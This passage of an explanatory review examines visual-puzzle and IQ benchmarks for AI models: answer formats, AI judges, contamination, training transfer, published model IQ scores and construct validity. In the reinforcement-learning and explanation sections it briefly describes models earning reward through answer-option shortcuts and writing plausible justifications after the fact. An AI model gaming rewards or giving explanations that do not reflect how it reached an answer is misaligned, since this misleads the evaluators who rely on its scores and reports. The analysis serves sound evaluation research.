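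| Claude Opus 5 | 179 (86%) | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 190 (91%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 177 (85%) | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) | 184 (88%) |

Qwen's accuracy fell from 69% to 23%, about what guessing would score, when it described the puzzle badly. The drop was similar within matrices (74% to 24%) and within sequences (72% to 24%), so Qwen wasn't just describing the easier formats better. Even within a format, a cluttered puzzle may be harder both to describe and to solve, so the misreading didn't necessarily cause the wrong answer.

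Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost equally accurate whether their description was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they still answered 90% and 88% of puzzles correctly. These figures are imprecise because each model gave only about 30 incorrect descriptions, but the 95% confidence intervals go down only to the low 70s, which is still far above chance.

Errors by the judge, GPT-5.2, can't explain this. People agreed with it on 92.8% of all 1,045 descriptions, and a second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with it on 97.4%. For Claude Opus 5, people disagreed with GPT-5.2 on 13 descriptions. Even if GPT-5.2 had wrongly rejected all 13, there would still be 17 bad descriptions, and Claude Opus 5 would have solved at least 14 of those puzzles. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation leaves 15 bad descriptions, with at least 11 of those puzzles solved.

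Some errors in the descriptions may not have mattered, such as a misreported colour in an incorrect option. The models could also still use the picture when they answered, so they didn't have to rely on their descriptions. Another likely reason is that both models can reason before they begin the visible reply. They may have solved the puzzle first, then written the description as a summary for the reader rather than a step towards the answer. GPT-4o doesn't reason in advance like this, and it got only 2 of 16 right after a bad description, despite solving 85% of the puzzles overall.

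The method doesn't work as a diagnosis for the two strongest models. Of Claude's 19 mistakes, 16 (84%) followed a correct description. But 86% of all Claude's descriptions were correct, so we would expect about 16 even if the descriptions had nothing to do with the answers. The 16 mistakes therefore can't be assumed to be failures of reasoning.

DiagVRIQ is also much easier than the puzzles that strong models usually fail. Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of the DiagVRIQ sequences, compared with 28% of the abstract sequences in the main benchmark. The causes of its few mistakes on DiagVRIQ might not explain why it does so badly on the harder set.

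The results for weaker models don't support the first version's claim about perception either. In that version, none of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 55 failures were due to reasoning alone. On DiagVRIQ, 40 of the model's 101 mistakes followed a correct description. Some of those descriptions may have left out a crucial detail, so the 40 may not all be reasoning failures, but some probably are. The later version is more cautious. It presents the judge's verdict as a measure of whether the description is correct, and warns against treating it as direct evidence of how the model represents the picture internally.

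### Helping the model to see

*VRIQ* also reports two interventions, which are better evidence of cause than a correlation between descriptions and answers. The first gives models the checked reference description along with the picture and the question. The description lists what is in every panel and option, without naming the rule or favouring any answer. If a model then solves a puzzle it had failed, misreading was probably at least part of the problem.

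On some puzzles, LLaVA gave a wrong description and a wrong answer, then switched to the right answer once it had the reference description. In other cases the description wasn't enough. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified everything in one puzzle correctly but used the wrong rule, and it still got the answer wrong with the reference description. In an odd-one-out puzzle, a model recognised all the objects but grouped them in a way that couldn't single out one of them. The researchers didn't try giving reference descriptions to Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where this would have been most useful because those models' own descriptions reveal so little.

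In the second intervention, OpenAI's o3 could use tools to crop, enlarge and rotate the picture, and to run short Python programs. Its average accuracy rose from 33.8% without tools to 50.4% with them on abstract puzzles, and from 55.8% to 82.7% on puzzles with natural images. This comparison is much more informative than the one in the paper's first version, which compared o3 with tools only to other models without them and so did not separate the benefit of the tools from o3's own ability.

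The tools clearly help, but not only with perception. In one puzzle, a compass makes a quarter turn at each step, and o3 used its tools to rotate the image, then compared the result with the options. Working out how something looks after a turn is the main reasoning task in a rotation puzzle, so the tool did part of the reasoning. Running programs can help with calculation as well as counting, and a series of tool calls gives the model more opportunity to think.

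A model with tools can still misread the picture or miss the rule. In a puzzle about stacks of logs, o3 cropped the pictures and counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs. It then said this was the Fibonacci sequence, which begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and looked for a stack of eight. The rule didn't match its counts, and it also miscounted the logs in the answer options, where some were partly hidden.

o3 spent almost six minutes on another puzzle, a matrix of black and white circles. It made 13 crops and tried eight times to detect the circles automatically, but missed some. It also never found the rule, so accurate counts alone wouldn't have been enough. The rule was to remove from the third column any circle that was black in both of the first two.

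## Can a model score well without being good at this kind of reasoning?

A right answer can be as hard to interpret as a wrong one, because the answer options may have helped the model, it may have reached the answer through bad reasoning, or it may have been trained on very similar puzzles.

### What the answer options do

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* shows how much the answer format matters. It tested ten models on the same 200 text matrices in two formats, one with eight answer options and one where the model had to write the missing string. GPT-5 scored 54.0% with options and 60.5% without them, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% and 38.5%. Without options, GPT-5 rose from fourth place to first, and Claude fell from third to eighth.

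Answer options help a solver who has found only some of the rules. Suppose the missing string must have five characters and start with a digit. Four of the wrong options have the wrong length, and the other three start with a letter. A solver who notices only the length rule can eliminate four options and guess among the remaining four, with a 25% chance of being right. If the same solver has to write the string instead, the string will start with a digit only by luck.

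The program makes the wrong options by altering the correct string, for example by swapping two characters or adding one. The correct string may therefore be identifiable as the one most similar to the others. RAVEN's original options have the same flaw.

Blind guessing explains only part of Claude's drop. With eight options, a model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 56%, so if guessing were the only cause, Claude's score would have fallen to about 50%, not 38.5%. The other 11 points or so were probably lost because Claude could no longer rule out wrong options and because it made mistakes in writing the strings. Claude ran with reasoning turned off, so it had to write each string without working through the puzzle first. That can't fully explain such drops, since Gemini 3 Pro did reason and still lost 12.5 points.

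Answer options can also mislead a model, since one that reasons at length may settle on a plausible wrong option. The researchers found some evidence of this. Turning off reasoning in the four models that allowed it improved accuracy on the multiple-choice text puzzles (p = 0.021) but made no clear difference when the models wrote their own answers (p = 0.83). However, some models had run out of space while reasoning. Checking eight strings probably takes more space than writing one, so unfinished replies could also explain the result.

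Writing an answer also has the advantage that any string that obeys the rules counts as correct, but seven of the ten models still did worse without options. GPT-5 solved only 13 more puzzles without them in a single run, which could be luck, but Claude's loss of 35 is too large to be luck.

The nine people in the human trial averaged 43.0% with answer options and 44.4% without, on 15 puzzles in each format. Some did better with options and others without. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to the format comes more from the models than from the task. The trial is too small to show this, because one answer changes a person's score by almost seven percentage points.

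The obvious remedy is to test both formats and report both scores, but written answers have their own problems. The marking program has to recognise every correct answer, and its conventions can affect the score. For example, if a rule requires an even number of vowels, this program rejects a string with none, although zero is even. To answer a picture matrix, the model would have to draw the missing figure or describe it precisely.

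Requiring written answers can also make a test too hard to be informative. In *VisuRiddles*, by Yan and colleagues, models must fill in a complete sudoku grid. This makes guessing useless, but more than half of the models scored zero. Most of the other puzzles have four options, with the correct answers spread almost evenly over A, B, C and D, so a model that always picks the same letter does about as well as one that guesses at random.

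### Right answers with bad explanations

Another approach is to mark the explanation as well as the answer. *IQBench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 questions on ten topics, 390 of which have no answer options. People wrote the expected reasoning for most questions. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each model's answer was right and its explanation sound.

On number series, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 42 of 50 answers right, but the judge approved only 29 of its explanations, so at least 13 right answers came with a rejected explanation. Some of the rejected explanations may have been sound, because a number series can have more than one valid rule and the judge compared each explanation with the expected one.

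Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer was also common. In one puzzle, o4-mini correctly worked out that the figures were mirror images, then chose the wrong option. The table compares o4-mini's answers with the marks for its explanations. Three human experts also marked a sample of 100 explanations, about ten per topic.

| Topic | Right answers (%) | Explanations approved by GPT-4o-mini (%) | Explanations approved by experts (%) |
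|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | 94 | 90 | 97 |
| Figure series | 60 | 90 | 86 |
| 3D spatial puzzles | 34 | 82 | 23 |
| Anagrams, first set | 2 | 10 | 33 |
| Anagrams, second set | 14 | 14 | 37 |
| All ten topics | 59 | 70 | 68 |

(The paper gives o4-mini's average accuracy as 61.5%, but its ten scores average 58.6%.)

The overall averages of 70% and 68% are close only because large disagreements between the AI judge and the experts cancel out. The judge was far more generous than the experts on 3D puzzles and stricter on anagrams. Pham and colleagues still conclude from these averages that the judge is a reliable substitute for people. The experts also disagreed with each other. One approved 90% of the explanations for the first set of anagrams, while the other two approved 0% and 10%.

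The judge's main limitation is that it never sees the picture, so it can't verify an explanation of how a cube unfolds, however convincing it sounds. On the 3D puzzles, the judge approved at least 24 explanations that led to a wrong answer, even though it had the correct answer and instructions to check whether the reasoning supported that answer.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have been biased towards other OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o4-mini were the only models whose explanations scored far above their answers on 3D puzzles. For the Google and Anthropic models, the two scores were within six points of each other.

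In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, the November 2026 study of visual reasoning in Turkish, Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly answered 89% of a set of puzzles from *PuzzleVQA*, but its solutions averaged only 50 out of 100 for logical consistency. Gemini 3 Pro answered every puzzle correctly and averaged 90. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the solutions in pairs, without being told which model had written them.

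Both models had probably been given the answers before they produced these scores. The researchers put the correct answer in the prompt to generate worked solutions for training, and Gemini 3 Pro's perfect score suggests that the solutions they judged came from that process. If so, the 89% only shows how often Qwen3-VL-Flash ended with the answer it already had, and its low consistency score shows how badly it justified a known answer, not how it solves puzzles unaided. A score of 50 is an average rating, so it doesn't mean that half of the solutions were logical.

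The example does show why a model's written explanation may not be what produced its answer. A model can start with an answer from a prompt, a guess or earlier reasoning, then write a plausible argument for it. Better judges wouldn't solve this problem, because even a perfectly logical explanation could have been written after the model had its answer.

Testing whether the model can apply the rule in its explanation is more informative. If the stated rule is that the number of shapes goes up by one, researchers can give the model several new puzzles in which that rule and the likely shortcuts lead to different answers. If a program generated the puzzle, they can also check the facts in the explanation against the program's record, without an AI judge.

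### Have the models seen the puzzles before?

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is a particular risk for these benchmarks because many share public sources. Yan and colleagues took most of *VisuRiddles* from China's national civil service examination, which also supplied most of *MM-IQ* and part of *VISUALPUZZLES*. The human scores and expert explanations came from Fenbi, a platform for people preparing for the exam. A model's training data could therefore include a puzzle along with its answer and the reasoning behind it. The publicly available Mensa tests carry the same risk.

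However, seeing puzzles in training doesn't guarantee a good score. GPT-5 scored only 31% to 38% on the five main categories of *VisuRiddles*, where guessing would score 25% and people scored 59% to 68%. If it had seen these puzzles, it had learned little from them. Contamination is a more serious concern when a model scores well.

The RAVEN matrices in *VisuRiddles* give a better clue to whether a high score reflects reasoning ability. Yan and colleagues made 100 of them with RAVEN's public program, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 62%, compared with 29% for GPT-5. But Qwen solved only 10% of the RAVEN-style matrices from their own generator, although those should have been easier. GPT-4o, by contrast, solved 14% of the first set and 20% of the second.

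Qwen may have trained on RAVEN's public puzzles, or it may have exploited the flaw in their answer options. The two sets also look different, so Qwen may perceive one more accurately than the other. Whatever the cause, its 62% doesn't show a general ability to solve matrix puzzles.

One remedy for memorisation is to alter existing puzzles. For *IQBench*, Pham and colleagues edited some of their source pictures and used others as inspiration for new questions. The most useful alterations change the correct answer, because a model that repeats a memorised answer will then be wrong. Comparing scores on the original and altered versions would show how much memory helps, but *IQBench* doesn't report this comparison. The researchers also removed questions with similar wording, which prevents duplicates within the benchmark but can't show whether a question was in a model's training data.

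Generating new puzzles is a stronger remedy. *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that makes 25 types of visual task. GPT-5 scored 51.1% on them, well below people. According to *Appendix to SPHINX*, the program picks the settings for each puzzle, draws figures such as polygons, clocks or gears, and works out the answer. In one odd-one-out task, it draws four strips of repeated figures, three with the same kind of symmetry and one with a different kind.

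A model can't have memorised a puzzle created after its training, but it may have been trained on others from the same program. Generated puzzles can also have shortcuts. In *SPHINX*'s sorting tasks, the program makes most wrong options by swapping two items in the correct order. If the options are ABCD, BACD, ABDC and CBAD, the most common letters in the four positions are A, B, C and D, so a model can find the correct answer without looking at the shapes. RAVEN has the same flaw, and generating new puzzles doesn't remove it.

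The third remedy is to keep the test private, as ARC Prize does with the puzzles that decide its contest. This protects against memorising and training on the test, but outsiders can't check private puzzles for ambiguous answers or shortcuts. It's also hard to keep the puzzles secret when testing a commercial model, because the tester usually has to send them to the company's servers.

### What does practice improve?

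A model that learns to reason better through training should improve on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle as well as those it practised. In an early attempt, a version of Qwen2-VL was trained on MaRs-VQA, a set of 1,440 matrix puzzles designed by psychologists. It reached human accuracy on that set but generalised poorly. According to the Turkish study, the model kept its other abilities.

The table shows more recent results for two small models. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their generated puzzles, and the Turkish study trained Qwen3-VL-8B on *PuzzleVQA* and *MM-IQ*.

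| Model | Test | Practised this kind? | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All of *VisuRiddles* | Mostly | 24.6 | 46.8 |
| | "Other" puzzles in *VisuRiddles* | No | 24.6 | 55.1 |
| | VisuLogic, a separate benchmark | Partly | 26.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | *PuzzleVQA* | Yes | 34 | 72 |
| | BİLSEM, Turkish questions for gifted pupils | No | 24 | 26.7 |
| | Visual Puzzles (not the Wechsler subtest) | No | 16 | 22 |

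The Turkish study's results don't support its conclusion that models can "genuinely learn logical deduction". Overall accuracy rose from 24.7% to 48.8%, but almost all the visible improvement was on *PuzzleVQA*, where the test puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles. The changes on the two sets not used in training are small enough to be due to chance, as each set had at most 100 test questions.

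The overall gain is probably exaggerated too. The untrained model's 24.7% is the average of its three scores in the table, but the trained model's three scores average 40.2%, not 48.8%, so the two overall figures don't seem comparable. The researchers also picked this version because it scored highest on the test set among 12 combinations of model and training data, so luck probably helped it. Even 48.8% is below what GPT-5.2 (51%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (64%) scored without this training.

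### When training makes a model worse

The study's less successful runs show that the quality of the worked solutions matters. The best version learned only from solutions by Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers added solutions by Qwen3-VL-Flash, overall accuracy fell to 32.3%.

| Training solutions | Accuracy (%) | Empty outputs (%) | Repetition (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
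| Gemini 3 Pro only | 48.8 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 215 |
| Both models | 32.3 | 42.3 | 52.0 | 553 |
| Both, with extra solutions and wrong answers removed | 40.5 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 227 |

Many runs got stuck. In one example, a model trained on *PuzzleVQA* solutions correctly described three overlapping circles, then repeated that the overlapping numbers added up to 10 until its output was cut off.

The biggest problem for the model trained on both sets of solutions was clearly failing to finish puzzles, so its fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that it reasoned worse. If none of the empty outputs counted as correct, it got about 56% of its remaining answers right, compared with 49% for the best version, though it may have finished mainly the easier puzzles.

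After the researchers removed solutions with wrong answers, accuracy fell further, to 27.0%. This suggests that a solution can reach the right answer and still be a bad example to learn from. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers also generated two more solutions to each problem, which gave the model more varied reasoning to imitate.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

The Turkish study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The study cites Chu and colleagues (2025), who found that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce memorisation while reinforcement learning generalises better. It also cites Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that supervised fine-tuning can be more reliable for smaller models with limited data.

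Yan and colleagues' model gained 22 points on *VisuRiddles*, about 15 from fine-tuning on 20,000 generated puzzles with worked solutions and the other 7 from reinforcement learning on 4,000 more puzzles. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each puzzle five times, earning one reward for a correct answer and another for using the right format.

The researchers based their generator's rules on tests such as the civil service examination, which supplied most of the benchmark's puzzles. Much of the improvement could therefore come from practice with the rules that exam uses most often. The exception is the 69 puzzles labelled "Other", which include fitting flat shapes together and finding patterns in written characters, tasks the generator doesn't cover. The model solved 17 of them before training and 38 afterwards, too large a rise to be luck.

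The model improved much less on VisuLogic, where accuracy rose by only 4.6 points, to 30.6%, while people score 51.4%. Unfamiliar kinds of puzzle don't fully explain the smaller gain, because on spatial puzzles, which the model had practised, accuracy rose by 27 points on *VisuRiddles* but only 9 on VisuLogic. VisuLogic may simply be harder, since people also score lower on it. Reinforcement learning designed for VisuLogic didn't work any better, and the same small model reached only 28.0%.

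Alam and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on *SPHINX*'s tasks and improved results on visual reasoning benchmarks from other sources. Gains on outside benchmarks are better evidence of general improvement than gains on new puzzles from the same program, because shortcuts in the program's answer options are less likely to work elsewhere.

However, when training rewards only the final answer, a model can earn the reward without reasoning well. On a four-option puzzle, a model that guesses earns it a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning it writes. In *SPHINX*'s sorting tasks, a model that found the answer by comparing the options would earn the same reward as one that compared the shapes. A stricter test would keep whole types of task out of training and use them only for testing, as Barrett and colleagues did with combinations of rules in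 PGM.

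## Does a puzzle score measure a model's intelligence?

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of new matrix puzzles without shortcuts or practice on similar ones. It is clearly good at matrix puzzles, but that alone isn't very interesting. Psychologists give people these puzzles because a person's score helps predict what else they can do, and it isn't obvious that this holds for a model's score.

### Why a matrix score is informative about a person

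People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond simple intelligence tests* describes a study of many intelligence-related tasks in which nearly all the scores correlated positively with one another. The general factor summarizes this pattern and accounts for much of the variation between people's scores.

These correlations can be used to predict one test score from another. If matrix and vocabulary scores have a correlation of 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on matrices will typically be one standard deviation above average on vocabulary (2 × 0.5 = 1). The prediction will be wrong for many individuals, but it's more accurate overall than guessing an average vocabulary score for everyone.

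An IQ also depends on norms from comparable people who took the test with the same instructions and time limit, normally without having seen the puzzles before.

### What would have to be true of models

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so test makers have to show that scores behave as a theory of intelligence predicts. For example, scores on a test of fluid intelligence should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of fluid intelligence than with scores on tests of something else.

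Psychologists have decades of such evidence for matrices, but it all comes from people. A model might be good at matrices and bad at things that nearly everyone with the same score can do. This happened with verbal tests in 2023, when a psychologist gave ChatGPT part of the Wechsler scale. It got the maximum score on two subtests and a verbal IQ of 155, according to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. But it couldn't answer a trick question about the name of the father of Sebastian's children, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase.

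Each item would also have to relate to the ability in the same way for models as for people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check for it even between groups of people.

| Items | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 with cluttered pictures and easy rules | 15 right | 5 right |
| 15 with clear pictures and hard rules | 5 right | 15 right |
| Total | 20 right | 20 right |

The norm table would give the model and the person the same IQ. But the model found three times as many hard rules as the person, and failed mostly on pictures that the person found easy to read. The same total therefore reflects different abilities.

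Most models don't find the same items hard as people do. Different matrix tests also seem to agree poorly with each other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues that its text and picture matrices measure the same thing, because fluid intelligence is by definition independent of format. If so, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Across the ten models, however, the correlation between picture and text scores is only about 0.05 when the text puzzles have answer options, and 0.13 when they don't. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the results don't support the claim that both formats measure the same ability in models.

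### Four models with an IQ of 136

At least four models have had a published score of about 136 on the IQ scale, each from a different test.

| Model | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Verbal subtests of the Wechsler scale |
| o3 | Tracking AI's public test, the Mensa Norway puzzles |
| GPT-5.5 | AI IQ, a website that converts benchmark results into an IQ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tracking AI's private test |

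The o3 score is from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the GPT-5.5 score is from VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, and the GPT-5.6 score is from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

These figures don't mean that the four models are equally capable. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 50 on the Wechsler scale's perceptual index, and AI IQ puts it at about 75.

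AI IQ, a site created by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, estimates a model's IQ from 12 existing benchmarks instead of giving it an IQ test. The site groups the benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, converts each result into an IQ using "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", then averages the four groups. These IQs therefore depend on someone's judgement of what IQ a given benchmark score corresponds to, not on how a sample of people did.

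VentureBeat quotes supporters who find the site's charts easier to follow than a large table of results. That's a fair point about presentation, since the order of the models may be roughly right even if the IQs aren't. Critics object that models' abilities are too uneven for a single number, and that the site doesn't publish the exact calculations behind its curves. Averaging does hide unevenness, since a model with scores of 160, 150, 120 and 90 would get the same IQ as one with 130 in every group, although the two would be useful for quite different things.

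### How Tracking AI calculates an IQ

The website Tracking AI, run by the American journalist Maxim Lott, tests more than 30 models every week on puzzles made for people. It uses the Mensa Norway test, which has 35 puzzles and a 25-minute time limit for people. Some models get the original pictures, and others get a description in words. The site counts the correct answers, converts the count into an IQ, and publishes the average of the last seven runs.

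| Right answers | IQ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | Some models in early 2024 |
| 25 | Just over 120 | o1 in September 2024 |
| 34 | 148 | A model with one mistake |
| 35 | 151 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (with pictures) in September 2026 |

(The count for o1 is from The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, and the other figures are from the 网易 article.)

The bottom of this scale is misleading because an IQ of 64 is consistent with no ability at all. It corresponds to six right answers, about what someone would get by guessing. Lott handled this sensibly in *AIs ranked by IQ*, a March 2024 post, by simulating a million random guessers and reporting what share of them each model beat, along with its number of right answers.

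In the same post, ChatGPT-4 went from "unscoreable" to an IQ of 85 once Lott had put the puzzles into words. A description can supply some of the reasoning as well as the perception, so an IQ based on descriptions isn't comparable with the IQ of a person who had only the pictures. This matters less for recent models that get the same score from the pictures.

Scores above 145 are extrapolated. The version for people stops there, and Tracking AI extends it to 151 by continuing the conversion from right answers to IQ. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in 1,500 has an IQ of 148 or more, and about one in 3,000 has 151 or more, so one more correct answer roughly halves the share of people that a model supposedly matches. Checking such scores would take a very large norm sample, because even the Wechsler sample of 2,200 people would be expected to include fewer than one with an IQ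 of 151 or more.

Reported scores can also change by several points without much change in ability. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives that model 150, while VentureBeat cites a ranking that gives it 145. Each puzzle is worth three points, so the difference is less than two right answers.

The two models that scored 151 have reached the test's maximum score. The leading models now differ mainly on the last few puzzles. Nearly every model solves the first ten, but only five solved puzzle 35 and only two solved puzzle 33.

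### What the private test adds

The Mensa Norway puzzles are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Averaging seven runs doesn't correct for this, because a model that has memorised an answer will keep getting it right. After o1's high score in 2024, Lott therefore wrote new puzzles and kept them offline. o1 still led the other models on these, which suggests its improvement was real.

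Scores on the private test have been lower.

| Model | Public test | Private test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 | 136 | 9 |

Contamination could explain why models score lower on the private test, but so could harder puzzles or a stricter conversion from right answers to IQ. Researchers would have to give both tests to the same people to separate these explanations. If people also scored lower on the private test, harder puzzles or stricter scoring could explain the gap without contamination.

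GPT-5.6 was the first model to pass 130 on the private test, in July 2026. Several versions of it got the same score, 136, including ones that worked from pictures. They may all have failed on the same few puzzles. Claude Fable 5 came second with 130. Models had already passed 140 on the public test, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026).

The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 can solve difficult matrix puzzles it is unlikely to have memorised. It is also evidence of rapid progress since April 2025, when o3 scored 116. Both conclusions would hold even if the site published only the number of right answers.

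The score of 136 is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 is more intelligent than 99% of people, which is what 136 would mean on a properly normed test. ETtoday's report doesn't describe a norm sample for the private puzzles, so it isn't clear how many people would do worse on them. ETtoday points out that an IQ score doesn't cover abilities such as factual accuracy, using tools or planning long tasks.

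The bigger problem is that GPT-5.6's results on other puzzles are inconsistent with its IQ score. A person who scored 136 on a matrix IQ test would probably be well above average on other visual puzzles too. In *VRIQ*, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the human volunteers in all ten categories, including abstract matrices. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 145 on the public Mensa test but did little better than guessing on abstract odd-one-out puzzles.

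Some of this difference may be due to the test settings and the choice of volunteers. But a person's IQ is useful because it helps predict their results on other tests taken on other days. If a model's result can fall from the top 1% of people to below average with a different set of puzzles, its IQ doesn't have the same predictive value.

### Do models' scores go together?

Models might still have a general factor of their own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* looked for one in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, which cover areas such as science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many tests. They found that one factor was enough and accounted for 75% of the variance.

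Each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The highest was 0.943, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the lowest was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in that benchmark's scores that the factor explains. This share was 89% for GPQA Diamond, 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, and 75% on average across all ten benchmarks.

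This is strong evidence that models good at one of these benchmarks tend to be good at the others. It doesn't show that models have something like human general intelligence. A simpler explanation is that the 156 models differ greatly in size, age and amount of training, and a newer, larger model usually beats an older, smaller one at everything. Testing children aged 4 to 16 together would also produce a large factor that mostly reflected age, because the oldest would do better at nearly everything. Human test norms avoid this problem by comparing people with others of the same age. A fairer test for models would compare ones of similar size and date, to see whether those that are better at mathematics are still better at the rest.

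The analysis also didn't include any matrix puzzles, so it can't show that a matrix score measures the factor. NeuroCognition did compare its own tests, including picture matrices, with other benchmarks. The correlation between picture matrices and a general average of 11 benchmarks was only 0.09. In people, by contrast, matrix tests are among the better indicators of the general factor. If the 0.09 is accurate, a model's matrix score is almost no guide to its general capability.

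Models' scores on picture matrices correlated strongly, at 0.87, with their scores on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The researchers take this as a sign that both measure abstract visual reasoning, which standard benchmarks often miss. But only six of their models had ARC-AGI-2 scores.

| Model | Picture matrices (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5 | 27.9 | 9.9 |
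| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| o4-mini | 20.7 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.6 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 8.6 | 5.3 |

The bottom four models have almost the same ARC-AGI-2 score, so the correlation depends mainly on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation falls to 0.75, which isn't statistically significant with five models. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest matrix score, 49.3%, but isn't in the comparison because it had no ARC-AGI-2 score. If it had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-2, like most of the others, the correlation would have been 0.43 instead of 0.87.

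The correlations are also too uncertain to show whether matrices measure a special visual ability, general capability or neither. With six models, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. If the correlation of 0.09 comes from all ten models, its interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The intervals overlap, and the true correlations could be the same.

The researchers also paired their other two tests with benchmarks meant to require the same ability. The spatial memory test had a correlation of 0.43 with a task on tracking information over a long text, and card sorting had a correlation of 0.24 with a task on switching between topics. Neither correlation was significant. The researchers suggest that the paired tasks place different demands on a model. That may be true, but it also shows how uncertain it is that a test measures the same ability in models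 as in people.

### Should machines take human tests?

People argued about this well before vision-language models existed. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI developers to try their systems on IQ tests. David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 with *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet*. They agreed that IQ tests were better than judging AI by a single skill such as chess, because the tests cover several abilities. But they pointed out that fairly simple programs could already pass some IQ tests without being intelligent in any broader sense. They preferred tests with a mathematical definition of difficulty, based roughly on the length of the shortest program that could produce a pattern. Such a definition doesn't depend on which puzzles people find hard.

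In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues argue that a human test is calibrated for a particular population, so using it on a model without new evidence of validity risks misdescribing what the test measures. They accept that new tests for AI could borrow the methods psychologists use to develop and check human ones.

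Galatzer-Levy and colleagues see human tests as a good starting point for assessing models. The Wechsler scale covers several abilities with well-established norms, so it can show where a model is relatively strong or weak, as it did in 2024, when it revealed a gap between verbal and visual performance. But the researchers call it "unwarranted" to assume that the brain and a model have a similar structure, and write that the two may use significantly different mechanisms for each task.

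Critics can reply that this caveat undermines some of the paper's conclusions. If the mechanisms may differ, a low score on Picture Completion doesn't show that a model lacks the ability the subtest measures in people. The researchers still infer from such scores that models have a "fundamental architectural bottleneck" and can't pick out the essential parts of a scene.

Supporters of human tests can reasonably reply that a general model differs from a simple program. A program written to solve number series can do nothing else, so its score is evidence of its programmer's ability. GPT-5.6 can also write software and discuss history, so its success on matrices is more interesting as evidence of intelligence. This reply is weaker if developers train their models on similar puzzles, because the models then have some of the same specialized preparation.

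Supporters can also argue that the human comparison is hard to replace. A score of 60% on a new test for machines means little without a human score, such as 90%, to compare it with. The comparison requires only that people and models get the same items under similar conditions, not a theory of intelligence or an assumption that both use the same methods. The critics' argument applies to the further inference that a model that solves fewer of these puzzles than most people is less intelligent than most people.

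Galatzer-Levy and colleagues propose comparing models with each other instead, by regularly updating the AIQ Benchmark and setting new norms from reference models. This avoids treating a model as a member of the human population, but someone has to decide which models belong in the norm group. Suppose a model scores 80%. If the norm group averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model is two standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 130. If the group includes only recent leading models and averages 75% with the same standard deviation, the model's equivalent IQ is about 108. There is no natural population of models on which to base the norm group, and companies can release as many small variants as they like.

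The researchers have so far used only one reference model, which gives them a baseline for measuring progress but not norms, because norms require a distribution of scores. They also write that future work must "move beyond high-level intelligence quotients" to more basic parts of cognition, so they don't see a single number, such as their own "Artificial Intelligence Quotient", as the goal.

Tests designed for AI also need evidence of validity. Researchers designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, but the same model can get very different scores depending on the software around it. It is hard to say which score measures the model's intelligence.
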